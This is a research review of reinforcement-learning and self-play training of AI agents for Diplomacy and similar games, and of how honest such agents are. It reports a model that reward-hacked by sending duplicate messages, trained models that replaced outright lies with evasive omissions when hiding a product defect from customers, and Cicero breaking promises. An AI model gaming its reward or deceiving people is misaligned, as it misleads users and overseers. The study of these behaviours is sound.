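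The evidence doesn't show which method is better. DipLLM's lead over PPO may be due only to the amount of training, and no one seems to have compared DipLLM with a model trained by GRPO.

### Keeping only the successful games

There are few other attempts from 2026 to train language models for the no-press game. The closest is by Ni and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B on orders from successful games by DipNet. This is imitation learning, but it is related to reinforcement learning because keeping only the successful games amounts to giving them a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. In the example with four copies, the model would learn from copy 1 and ignore copies 3 and 4, whereas GRPO would also train it to avoid the orders in those two. And since the games come from DipNet, the model doesn't learn to correct its own habits.

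Ni and colleagues also tried replacing some of the real games with imagined ones, in which a language model predicted what would happen next. The model overestimated the chance that plans would succeed, mainly because it couldn't anticipate the other players. Even so, imagined games could improve what the trained player learned. The benefit for Diplomacy is small, because an exact rules engine already exists and needs almost no compute. The method is more promising for situations that no one can simulate exactly.

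An engine supplies the rules, but training also requires opponents. A model that trains against one weak program, such as DumbBot, mainly learns to beat it. DumbBot doesn't form alliances or punish betrayals, so games against it don't teach the model to handle either. Glickenhaus also trained his model against copies of itself and against a league, which is a pool of varied opponents.

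## Why is playing against itself not enough?

Copies of a model are the easiest opponents to obtain for reinforcement learning, since they are always available and improve as fast as the model does. In chess and Go, self-play produced programs that no human can beat. In seven-player Diplomacy, it has produced programs that do well in games with their own copies but badly with players they did not train with.

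### Why it works with two players

Suppose two training runs of a two-player zero-sum game find different Nash equilibria. Call the first player's policies x and x′, the second player's y and y′, and write u for the first player's expected score. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′)

The first step holds because x is a best reply to y. The second holds because y′ is the second player's best reply to x′, so switching to y can't hurt the first player. Swapping the two equilibria gives u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y), so all four scores are equal, and it doesn't matter which equilibrium each run found. In a balanced game, a player who plays their strategy from either equilibrium at least breaks even on average against any opponent.

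Self-play can work even in games with hidden information and huge numbers of possible moves. Stratego is a board wargame in which players can't see what the opponent's pieces are. Projects with budgets in the millions of dollars had failed to match its best human players. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that far surpassed those players and cost only a few thousand dollars. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a real-time strategy game, trained for seven days on four GPUs with only wins and losses as the reward. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

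### Too many equilibria

The proof fails when players can gain together, as in the earlier example where England or France can take Belgium with the other's support. Suppose both benefit if the attack succeeds and neither gains otherwise. If France attacks with probability q and otherwise supports, England succeeds with probability 1 − q if it attacks and q if it supports. The advantage of attacking is therefore 1 − 2q.

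If q happens to be 45% early in training, England does slightly better by attacking. England then attacks more often, which gives France more reason to support, until England always attacks and France always supports. If q had started at 55%, the roles would be reversed. Both outcomes are equilibria with equal rewards, so which one training reaches depends on chance. This is called the *equilibrium selection problem*.

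Copies from one training run always agree on the roles, but players from two separate runs agree only half the time. With ten independent choices like this, two runs agree on all ten about once in a thousand times.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behavior that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate. Researchers look for conventions by using *cross-play*, which pairs agents from different training runs. If agents score well with copies of themselves but badly with each other, their conventions are probably incompatible.

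The cooperative card game Hanabi is a standard example. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints from their partners. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) cites a program that averages 24.61 out of 25 points when playing with copies of itself, but notes that agents trained by self-play often rely on private conventions and do poorly with new partners.

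### DORA with two players and with seven

DORA makes it possible to separate the two difficulties of Diplomacy, because Bakhtin and colleagues used nearly the same method for two players and for seven. DORA started from random networks and trained without human games. On each turn of a training game, a policy network proposed 50 candidate actions per player, and a search computed an approximate equilibrium among them. The policy network then learned to imitate that equilibrium, and a value network learned to predict the scores. To discover new actions, DORA took good sets of orders, changed the orders of a few neighboring units, and kept any change that improved the expected score enough.

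The two-player version, France against Austria, uses the full map and the usual rules. Five people, ranked from 1st to 29th in this variant on webDiplomacy, played 26 games against DORA after as much practice as they wanted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. It scored 87% overall, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own random choices. This is clearly superhuman, but another program, trained only to exploit DORA, won 90.5% of its games against it.

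In seven-player games, the results depended on who else was playing. The table gives scores from 1v6 tests, where an equal share is 14.3%. SearchBot, the earlier program by Gray and colleagues, learned from human games. DNVI-NPU is a version of DNVI that also started from human games and kept using a human-trained network to propose moves during training.

| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
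|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| DNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DNVI-NPU | 2.2% |

Six copies of DORA held SearchBot to a score of 1.1%, so DORA can't simply be weak. The best evidence for incompatible conventions comes from the two DORA runs, which used the same method with different random numbers. Each did badly among copies of the other. A difference in skill could explain one of these low scores, but not both.

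Starting from human play helped a lot against SearchBot, but the benefit shrank as training went on. DNVI-NPU scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 updates and 28.4% after 300,000, a drop of more than two standard errors. Its score against six copies of DipNet also fell, from 45.6% to 35.9%. More self-play therefore made DNVI-NPU worse against opponents that play somewhat like people.

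### Diplodocus and its anchor

Diplodocus uses DORA's training loop but replaces its search with a version of piKL. The anchor policy, which imitates people, stays fixed while the model changes during training.

They also assumed that players differ in how closely they follow human habits. In each round of the search, Diplodocus draws the strength of each player's penalty at random. A player with a strong penalty plays like a typical human, while one with a weak penalty mostly pursues the best score. Diplodocus then picks its own move with a weak penalty. In effect, it looks for a strong reply to a mixed group of human-like players who don't know what kind of player it is. Its value network learns from games played this way, so it estimates what a position is worth when the others play like competent people.

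A simpler idea is to skip self-play and train against models that imitate people. BRBot does roughly this, with one player that only maximizes its score and six that stay very close to the imitation policy. A bot trained this way may learn to exploit blunders that the imitation models make and people don't.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* compares all of these programs. The table shows their results in the 200-game tournament against people, in which each program played 50 games, and in separate games with a varied pool of other programs.

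| Program | Rank in the tournament | Score against people | Score against programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 18% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 13% |

"High" and "Low" refer to the weaker of the two penalties that each version used in training. Diplodocus-High scored 14 points more than DORA, with a standard error of 5, so the anchor very probably helped. The tournament alone doesn't show a clear difference between Diplodocus and BRBot, but the games against programs do, because their standard errors are only 1 point. DORA's 13% is close to an equal share, so it was roughly an average player in this group. That is still a poor result for a method that beat the best humans at the two-player game.

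Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

### Seven copies of one language model

These programs are specialized networks, and the later work on language models is much smaller in scale. When Glickenhaus had one model play all seven powers, the copies largely left each other alone, which he called a "peace treaty".

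If self-play settles into peace, that peace can sustain itself. Untrained language models already hold their units too often, and a lone attack on an equally strong unit fails, so early attacks are likely to go unrewarded. If every copy of a game ends in a peaceful draw with similar scores, GRPO gets almost no training signal.

The peace depends on every player keeping it. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. Every pairing with an eight-billion-parameter model ended in mutual betrayal, because the small model betrayed its partner and the larger one did the same in response.

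Glickenhaus's remedy was his league of old checkpoints (saved versions of the model from earlier in training), the untrained base model and simple bots. In the league, a model loses games if its policy works only against current copies of itself, or if it forgets how to beat the old checkpoints. This makes the opponents more varied, but not necessarily more human, because the checkpoints descend from the same model and may share its conventions, and simple bots don't behave like people.

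He also tried matching the model with opponents of similar skill, but this failed. Skill matching is common because a model learns little from very easy or very hard games. In a league like this one, though, the opponents closest in skill tend to be the latest checkpoints, so skill matching largely brings back self-play. It also assumes that one number can describe how hard an opponent is, but the difficulty of a seven-player game depends on all the players, as DORA's results show.

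Ratings within a league can also mislead, because they measure strength only relative to the pool. Suppose a system keeps the average rating at 1500, and the pool contains a bot, the base model and the trained model, with true strengths of −100, 0 and 200. Their average strength is 33, so the trained model's rating is 1667. Later, the trained model's strength rises to 250, and three checkpoints with strengths of 200, 220 and 240 join the pool. The average strength is now 135, so the trained model's rating falls by 52 points to 1615, even though its strength has risen by 50. Tests against a fixed opponent such as DumbBot avoid this problem, but they measure only how well the model plays against that opponent.

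### Self-play in a bargaining game

Glickenhaus's model did not play against people, but *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested a self-trained language model with people in a simpler game. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each player has private values for the items. After a conversation, both secretly submit the items they want, and both score zero if the two lists don't add up exactly to the whole pool.

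If X and Y are the values of what the two players receive, the first player's reward is

R = X + λY

The game is fully cooperative when λ = 1, partly competitive when λ = 0, and zero-sum when λ = −1. Liao and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on each version for up to ten rounds. In each round, the model played 500 games against itself, and they fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average. They then collected 1,175 dialogues between people and models trained on the cooperative and partly competitive versions.

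| Game | Score with a copy, before and after | Score with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Partly competitive | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

The gains carried over to people, but the model mostly learned to complete the game, so this result contradicts the evidence from Diplomacy less than it seems to. In the partly competitive version, the model reached a valid agreement with people in 13.3% of games before training and 76.5% afterward. Dividing its scores by these rates gives about 6.0 points per agreement before and 6.4 after, so its bargaining hardly improved. Fine-tuning on 300 games between people worked about as well, with a score of 4.8.

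Some of what the model learned also worked better with copies of itself than with people. In the cooperative game, 89.6% of games between copies ended in a deal that couldn't be improved for one player without hurting the other, compared with 38.0% of games with people. Part of the reason was that the model's messages had become long, and people, unlike copies, didn't always read them to the end.

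In the zero-sum version, the model learned a private convention of submitting the items that the *other* player should receive. Suppose the players agree that one takes three books and the other takes two hats and a ball. If both submit the other's share, the lists still add up to the whole pool. But if the model does this with a person who follows the rules, both submit the person's share and the deal fails. In preliminary tests, about 95% of games with people ended without an agreement.

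Self-play failed even in the one version with a theoretical guarantee. In this game, the guaranteed score is only zero, which either player can force by refusing to agree. A player can therefore achieve it without learning how to make deals with strangers.

### Do language models already know human conventions?

Liao and colleagues suggest that self-play may be safer for language models because these models have learned from text by many people, so a model might act somewhat like a varied population even when it plays only itself. Their less optimistic explanation is that ten rounds were too few for the model to develop private habits.

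Results from Hanabi provide some support for the first explanation. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar et al., 2026) tested 17 language models and found that when a weaker and a stronger model played together, their score fell between the scores each got with copies of itself. Mixed teams of specialized agents trained by self-play often do much worse than that. The language models therefore seem to play in compatible ways, although the best averaged only about 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people.

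However, these models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement with each other doesn't prove that they agree with people. They also had no self-play training in Hanabi, so the result is weak evidence about whether such training would preserve the conventions. DNVI-NPU also began with human conventions, learned directly from Diplomacy games, and still got worse against human-like opponents with more training. Pretraining probably gives a language model a better start than DORA had, but an anchor still seems necessary for long runs. The original language model is a convenient anchor, and a penalty for departing from it should keep the messages in normal English. But it is a poor model of how people play Diplomacy, so it can't fully replace Diplodocus's anchor.

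A direct test would be to train the same language model by self-play several times, with different random seeds and no human anchor, and then have the resulting models play each other in 1v6 games. If pretraining fixes the conventions, each model should score close to 14.3% among copies of another. If it doesn't, the scores should fall toward DORA's 3–8%. About 200 games in each direction should be enough to distinguish the two outcomes.

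Cross-play alone can't settle the question, because all the runs could drift away from human play in the same direction. Checkpoints from throughout training would also have to play against people, or good imitations of them, to show whether their scores keep rising or peak and then fall, as DNVI-NPU's did. Dizdarević and colleagues built such a test for Hanabi, using imitations of human players trained on more than 140,000 human games. They keep these models on their own servers so that nobody can train against them. Researchers must register each experiment in advance and then get 1,000 games. No one seems to have run a comparable test for a language model trained by self-play in Diplomacy.

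## What happens when the model also negotiates while it is being trained?

Good Start Labs avoided the problems of self-play by training only one player. In December 2025 the company trained the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to play France in full-press games. Six copies of Grok 4 Fast, a cheap model from xAI, played the other powers and were not trained. The trained Qwen3 seems to be the only published general language model that learned Diplomacy by reinforcement learning while negotiating.

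### Playing through tools

The model plays through tool calls, short commands that the game software carries out. In its model card, the description that accompanies the LoRA, Good Start Labs counts 12 tools but names only 11. With these the model can:

- see the board, its units and their legal orders, and submit its own orders
- send messages and check for new ones
- write in a diary and read it later
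- list the files of the rulebook and open them
- end its part in the current phase

Each game stopped after ten phases, and the model could write up to 40 responses in each. A phase is a movement turn, a round of retreats or a winter adjustment, so ten phases run from spring 1901 to spring 1904 if nobody has to retreat. Such a short game gives France little reason to keep its promises toward the end. If France promises England peace and then attacks in fall 1903, England has only one movement turn left to retaliate.

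### What the reward pays for

The reward has several parts:

- 1 point for every center gained, and minus 1 for every center lost
- 0.2 points per phase for every center above the three that France starts with
- 0.02 points for every message in a movement turn, and minus 0.05 for every message in other phases
- minus 0.1 for a malformed tool call, and minus 0.5 if the game's transcript gets too long

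If France takes Spain in fall 1901 and keeps it, France earns 1 point for the capture and 0.2 points in each of nine phases, or 2.8 in total. Sending 20 messages in each of the seven movement turns also earns 2.8 points, whatever the messages contain.

The card gives these averages from the training games:

| Update | Reward | Centers | Responses per game | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 3.93 | 117 | 0.308 |
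| 6 | 4.39 | 4.29 | 140 | 0.346 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 4.68 | 170 | 0.352 |
| 18 | 6.42 | 4.81 | 181 | 0.481 |
| 24 | 7.01 | 4.87 | 221 | 0.355 |

France's average rose by 0.94 centers, which is too much to be chance with about 128 games per update. The final average was almost exactly an equal share of the board (4.86 centers), although a few centers may have had no owner. So the trained model seems to have played about as well as Grok 4 Fast.

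The later increase in reward may have little to do with better play. Between updates 12 and 24, the reward rose by 1.01 points, but France held only 0.19 more centers. Those would be worth about 0.53 points even if France took them in 1901. The model also wrote 51 more responses per game, which would be worth 1.02 points if all of them were messages in movement turns.

Entropy, which measures how varied the model's output is, peaked at 0.535 at update 17 and then fell without collapsing, so the loss of variety that can stall GRPO did not occur. However, the run stopped after 25 of 240 planned updates, and Glickenhaus's no-press model started to collapse only after about 30 updates.

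Good Start Labs also had no held-out test outside the training games, so all the figures in the table are training results for one power against one kind of opponent. No language model trained by reinforcement learning in full-press games has played against Cicero or people in any published test. It is unknown whether this kind of training produces a good negotiator by human standards.

### Searching 1,800 games for changes in behavior

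Researchers have studied the model's messages more closely than its playing strength. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, John Yan, Michael Yu and colleagues looked for changes in behavior over two full-press training runs, one successful and one that stopped improving.

The successful run is probably the one described on the model card. In both, the model played France, trained with GRPO for 25 updates and earned 0.02 points per message. Alex Duffy and Tyler Marques, who co-wrote the paper, also founded Good Start Labs. But neither document mentions the other. In a blog post about the paper, the researchers also describe transcripts of around 50,000 tokens (pieces of text), which exceeds the card's limit of 32,000. The two figures may cover different parts of the transcript.

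The researchers took 36 games from each update of each run, 1,800 in all, and generated hypotheses in two ways. In one, a language model summarized each game, then summarized the 36 summaries from each update, and finally listed what seemed to change during training.

The other way used a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). When a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers. In Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, one such list x has 5,376 numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum:

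x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N

Each d is a fixed pattern of 5,376 numbers, each f is the strength of that pattern for the current token, and N is about 262,000. Training pushes the sum to match x while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. Each pattern, or *feature*, then tends to respond to one recognizable concept, such as Napoleon.

Yan and colleagues ran the transcripts through Gemma, added up each feature's strength over a game, and looked for features that rose or fell during training. A language model then labeled these features and grouped related ones into hypotheses, such as the player issuing more ultimatums as training progressed. Since the features come from Gemma, they describe the text Qwen wrote and not Qwen's internal calculations, so we can't tell from them whether Qwen already planned to break a promise when making it.

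### Which hypotheses held up?

To test a hypothesis, the researchers showed a judge two excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and asked which came later. They compared the judge's accuracy with and without the hypothesis as a hint. When language models were the judges, 90% of the grouped SAE hypotheses significantly improved the judge's accuracy, compared with 45% of those from single features and 21% of those from the summaries.

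With 32 volunteers as judges, the results were mixed. Without a hint, they were right 48% of the time. The table shows some of the results with a hint:

| What the hint said would increase | Correct answers | Source of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to spheres of influence ("our borders") | 100% | SAE |
| Focus on attacking Germany | 89% | Summaries |
| Imperial role-play | 83% | SAE |
| Ultimatums | 80% | SAE |
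| Alliances against a shared enemy | 75% | SAE |
| Reflection on its own manipulation | 60% | SAE |
| Offers of explicit exchanges | 46% | SAE |
| Formal non-aggression pacts | 33% | SAE |
| Deceptive peace offers | 25% | Summaries |
| Messages in foreign languages | 20% | SAE |

These percentages are very uncertain. The study collected 277 answers for 18 hypotheses. If half of the answers came without a hint, each hypothesis got about eight answers with a hint. Someone who guessed eight times would get two or fewer right about 14% of the time.

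A high score is also less convincing because the researchers deliberately chose excerpts in which the behavior was easy to see. If only one excerpt contains royal titles and the hint is that these increase, the answer is obvious, even if titles were equally common throughout training. However, when the researchers repeated the test for the language-model judges with randomly chosen excerpts, the average improvement was nearly the same. There is also direct evidence for imperial role-play, since counts of words related to Napoleon and aristocratic titles rose along with the features.

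The evidence on alliances is mixed. The model seems to have talked more about shared enemies, but the volunteers' answers don't support an increase in formal pacts or explicit exchanges. Its growing hostility to Germany may be a habit suited to these particular games, in which it always played France against copies of the same model.

The change in tone may not have helped the model. A few high-scoring games with a Napoleonic France could have been enough for GRPO to spread the style. The run described on the card also had no KL penalty, which could explain why the SAE detected foreign languages and garbled text. The score for foreign languages was low partly because several pairs of excerpts in the test didn't contain any.

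### Did the model become more deceptive?

The summaries suggested that it did. According to one hypothesis, the model increasingly proposed peace or demilitarized zones just before attacking. As a hint, this hypothesis helped neither the language-model judges nor the volunteers.

But the test was a poor way to detect deception. At about 250 tokens, the excerpts were long enough to show a royal title but often too short to include both a promise and the orders that broke it. In one published message, France guarantees that its units will never enter Burgundy, but only later orders would show whether it kept its word. The researchers didn't systematically compare messages with orders, so their results don't show whether deception increased.

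The hypothesis about manipulation is no clearer. It concerns passages, often in the diary, where the model reflects on its own diplomatic maneuvers. With so few answers, the 60% score could easily be due to chance. An increase in such passages could also just mean that the model wrote more about its tactics.

### Duplicate messages and an unused button

The study found clearer evidence of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The model learned to send duplicate messages, each earning 0.02 points during a movement turn. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple search for repeated text confirmed both behaviors.

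Yan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking that spilled over into a similar action. The way GRPO assigns credit could also explain it. If games with many duplicate messages scored well and happened to contain duplicate diary entries, training would have reinforced both.

The failed run shows that training depended heavily on the model learning to use the software. Until update 9, its rewards were similar to those of the successful run, but a classifier using 20 SAE features could already tell the two runs apart fairly well at update 6. The difference came mainly from one feature, which tracked correct use of the tool that ends a phase. Only the successful model learned to use this tool. Some of the early improvement on the model card may therefore come from learning to operate the software, before any improvement in strategy or negotiation.

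To test whether the behaviors they had found were useful, the researchers also added ten of them, with example messages, to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They describe ten games with the new instructions and ten without, but their reported t-statistic of 2.91 matches twenty of each. With ten of each, the t-statistic would be 2.06, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time instead of 0.6%. The test also doesn't show which of the ten behaviors helped.

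### Does it help with other tasks?

Good Start Labs also says that training on Diplomacy made its model better at other tasks. In *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, Duffy (2026) reports an improvement of over 10% on other games, such as the card game Hanabi and the word game Wordle. He says the model also did better on Tau2, a test of customer support conversations, and AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of industrial operations such as equipment maintenance.

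The article's evidence is a single graph. The text doesn't say whether the 10% is relative or in percentage points, how many benchmarks the company tried, or how much the results varied between attempts. The company doesn't seem to have published a technical report, and the model card doesn't mention these benchmarks.

It also has a commercial interest in the result. According to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games*, Good Start Labs builds game environments and produces training data for AI labs. Every, which published Duffy's article, created the company and invested in it. Duffy names a customer, the American lab Arcee, which uses the Diplomacy environment to train its Trinity models.

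Some transfer is plausible, but it may not involve strategy. The Diplomacy reward penalized malformed tool calls, and customer support agents in Tau2 also have to use tools. Training on a routine office task with the same penalty might have worked as well. Since the LoRA is public, other researchers could repeat the benchmarks and compare it with a model trained on such a task.

### Better reasoning from simple games

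There is better evidence that training on games can transfer. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple trading game. This raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight reasoning benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a stronger model instead raised it to 39.7%.

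Models with more previous training gained much less. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a 7B model already trained to reason improved by 1.4. Good Start Labs also started from an instruction-tuned model, so these smaller gains are the more relevant comparison.

In the games too, standard training evidently provides much of what self-play added to the base model. Liu and colleagues measured win rates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in the three training games and three new ones. Self-play raised the base model's average from 18.7% to 59.5%, but the ordinary instruction-tuned version reached 57.6% without it. In the trading game, the instruction-tuned version did better than the self-play model, 46.2% to 33.2%.

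### Transfer between social games

A closer comparison to Diplomacy is *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used team games with hidden roles. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves pose as villagers, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. The researchers trained the model on this and two similar games and tested it on three others.

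Training began with supervised fine-tuning on winning turns by stronger models, followed by GRPO with wins and losses as the main reward. The learning model played one seat, frozen copies of its fine-tuned version played its teammates, and Gemma 3 27B played the other side. The 180 updates used 288 games each, about 52,000 in total, which is 16 times as many as the Good Start Labs run.

| Qwen3-4B's win rate against Gemma | Training games | New games |
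|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 updates of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |

Imitation taught the model the training games but hardly helped with new ones, while reinforcement learning helped with both. The 54.4% figure is favorable because it comes from a checkpoint that the researchers selected for its results on the new games. A second run with the same method peaked at 51.4% and fell to 38.1% by update 180. Ten runs with shorter batches and no such selection averaged 45.8% after 240 updates.

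The transfer was also fairly narrow. The trained model's overall rating across 17 competitive games rose, mainly because it did better in games with hidden roles. Its results in bluffing and social strategy games did not change significantly.

The last row of the table shows why the missing evaluation in the Diplomacy run matters. Between updates 180 and 240, the model got better at the training games and clearly worse at the new ones, but training rewards alone would have shown only the improvement.

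He and colleagues also compared ways of assigning models to players. When one model controlled both teams, its win rate on new games reached 42.8% after 40 updates, but training broke down around update 90. In *SPIRAL*, however, self-play transferred better than training against a fixed opponent. The results may differ because the games in *SPIRAL* have only two players and don't require teammates to coordinate. Good Start Labs trained one learner against frozen opponents, which is closer to the method that worked best for He and colleagues, although Diplomacy has no fixed teams.

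### Fewer false statements, more false accusations

Winning the social games requires both cooperation and deception, and the model improved at both. Players on the majority side shared more information and coordinated their votes. These gains carried over to games against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent the model had not trained against. The majority side's win rate in those games rose to 57.2%, up from 40.8% after fine-tuning.

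On the hidden side, the model won 74.4% of games against Gemma, up from 51.9%, but its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B stayed at 37.5%. It had apparently learned to fool Gemma specifically. A model trained only against Grok 4 Fast could have the same weakness.

The form of deception changed too. After 240 updates, hidden players accused someone they knew was innocent in 40% of their speeches, up from 22% after fine-tuning. Knowingly false statements of fact fell from 13% to 7%. Other players can check a false statement against the record of the game, but an accusation of suspicious behavior is hard to refute.

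Both sides also copied other players' speeches, much as the Diplomacy model repeated its messages. In one game of Werewolves, a player said it was suspicious that two others were trying to get Shirley voted out. Three teammates, including Shirley, repeated the accusation word for word. The copying worked, and the villagers voted out a werewolf.

A similar change in deception appeared outside the games. He and colleagues used AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a defect in a product it is selling. A language model played the customer, and language models judged the answers.

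| | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model truthful more often, even though the training examples came from games that reward deception. Reinforcement learning then reduced outright lies further, but the model replaced them with omissions and evasive answers, and the share of truthful conversations did not increase.

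## How honest was Cicero, and how is honesty in the game measured?

In the AI-LieDar conversations, the judges knew which fact the model had a reason to hide, so they could check its answers against that fact. Promises in Diplomacy are harder to judge because the speaker's plan is hidden.

### One promise, four outcomes

In the earlier example, England promises to support France's attack on Burgundy but could move to Picardy instead. There are four possible combinations of plan and order:

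| England's plan when it promises | England's order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support France | Supports France | Honest promise, kept |
| Support France | Moves to Picardy | Honest promise, broken |
| Move to Picardy | Moves to Picardy | Lie, and the promise is broken |
| Move to Picardy | Supports France | Lie, but the promise is kept |

In the fourth row, England intended to betray France but thought better of it, so France never learns of the lie.

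The second and third rows produce the same log of messages and final orders, as do the first and fourth. A player who keeps 90 of 100 promises could have told no lies at all or, in principle, 100. Duffy and colleagues used such logs to measure how reliable untrained language models are. One model played France in eight games, and a judge model picked out its promises and compared them with its orders. Kimi-K2 broke the largest share of its promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash the smallest, but we can't tell from this which of them lied more.

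Recording an agent's plan at the time it speaks makes it possible to tell all four rows apart. *When Agents Lie* (2026) does this in repeated games between language models, storing each agent's private plan, public announcement and final action separately. Its *premeditation rate* is the share of broken promises in which the announcement already differed from the plan. If England breaks ten promises and was already planning to break seven of them when it spoke, the rate is 70%. This works only if the recorded plan guides the agent's actions, and a language model can write down one plan and act on something else.

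Two other cases don't fit the table. In a misleading omission, England truthfully promises to stay out of the English Channel but doesn't mention Picardy. No statement contradicts the plan, so even a perfect record of plans wouldn't reveal the deception. In an honest mistake, England means to support France but enters the wrong order, which looks like a change of mind. The mistake can also be in the message: if England plans to support an attack on Burgundy but types "Belgium", the message contradicts the plan, as a lie would.

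### How often people lie

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues collected the standard data on human lying in Diplomacy for *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020). In 12 games, senders marked whether each message was a lie, and receivers marked whether they thought it was. The sender's label shows what the player believed when writing, so it can distinguish a lie from a later change of mind.

The players marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted these lies into 286 about moves, 28 that feigned trust or loyalty, 27 false excuses, 24 cases of withheld information and 459 others. (These add up to 824, 18 short of the total.) Comparing promised moves with orders could therefore reveal only about a third of the lies. The 24 cases of withheld information show that players sometimes regard an omission as a lie.

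### What Cicero's honesty covered

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta's *AI GAMEPLAY* page presents honesty as one of its tactics. The claim rests mainly on the intents that guided Cicero's messages and the filter against messages that contradicted those intents. In a public Q&A in December 2022, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its mind but did not intentionally lie. Andrew Goff, one of its designers, added that it only "lied" by accident.

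Cicero could change its mind easily. It chose the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a)

where u is the expected score and τ is the probability that a person would play a after the same conversation. Suppose that, after England's promise, people would support France 90% of the time and move to Picardy 1% of the time. The promise then adds 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.0135, in favor of support. Cicero would break it if Picardy were worth 1.4 percentage points more, when an average player scores 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues also say that Cicero did not model how its messages affected relationships over the long term, so its planner ignored much of what a betrayal costs.

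Some messages also contradicted the plan from the start. Brown and colleagues had 1,013 messages from an early version checked, and 20 contradicted it. Their filter caught 65% of these and 24% of the other messages. At those rates, slightly under 1% of the messages that passed would still contradict the plan. These contradictions were errors in writing the messages, but they would still mislead the recipient.

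The link between messages and plans was also limited to the current turn. For later turns, the writer received a prediction of what people would do, not a decision by the planner. Cicero could therefore promise England help next year without any plan to give it. Intents consist only of orders, so they did not constrain what Cicero said about the past or about itself.

### 24 games with labeled messages

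For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. The players knew they faced a program, but not which powers it controlled. They entered provisional orders before each negotiation and labeled every message they sent or received.

People marked 318 of their 7,395 messages as lies, or 4.3%, close to the rate in the earlier data. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that people lied to Cicero in 3.7% of messages and to each other in 0.6%. But they divided both counts of lies by all the messages people sent, and people wrote more than twice as many to Cicero as to each other. People lied in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to each other. They therefore lied to Cicero at more than two and a half times the rate they lied to each other, compared with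 about six times in the published figures.

The human players suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies and 7.1% of each other's. This is poor evidence that Cicero lied more, because the players were bad at spotting lies. They sent each other 45 lies and suspected 162 of each other's messages, but only five of those 162 were lies. Picking 162 messages at random would catch about three lies.

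Cicero didn't label its messages as honest or deceptive, so the researchers counted broken promises. A program translated each message into a formal description of the orders it mentioned, then checked whether the sender gave those orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken promises | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
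| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

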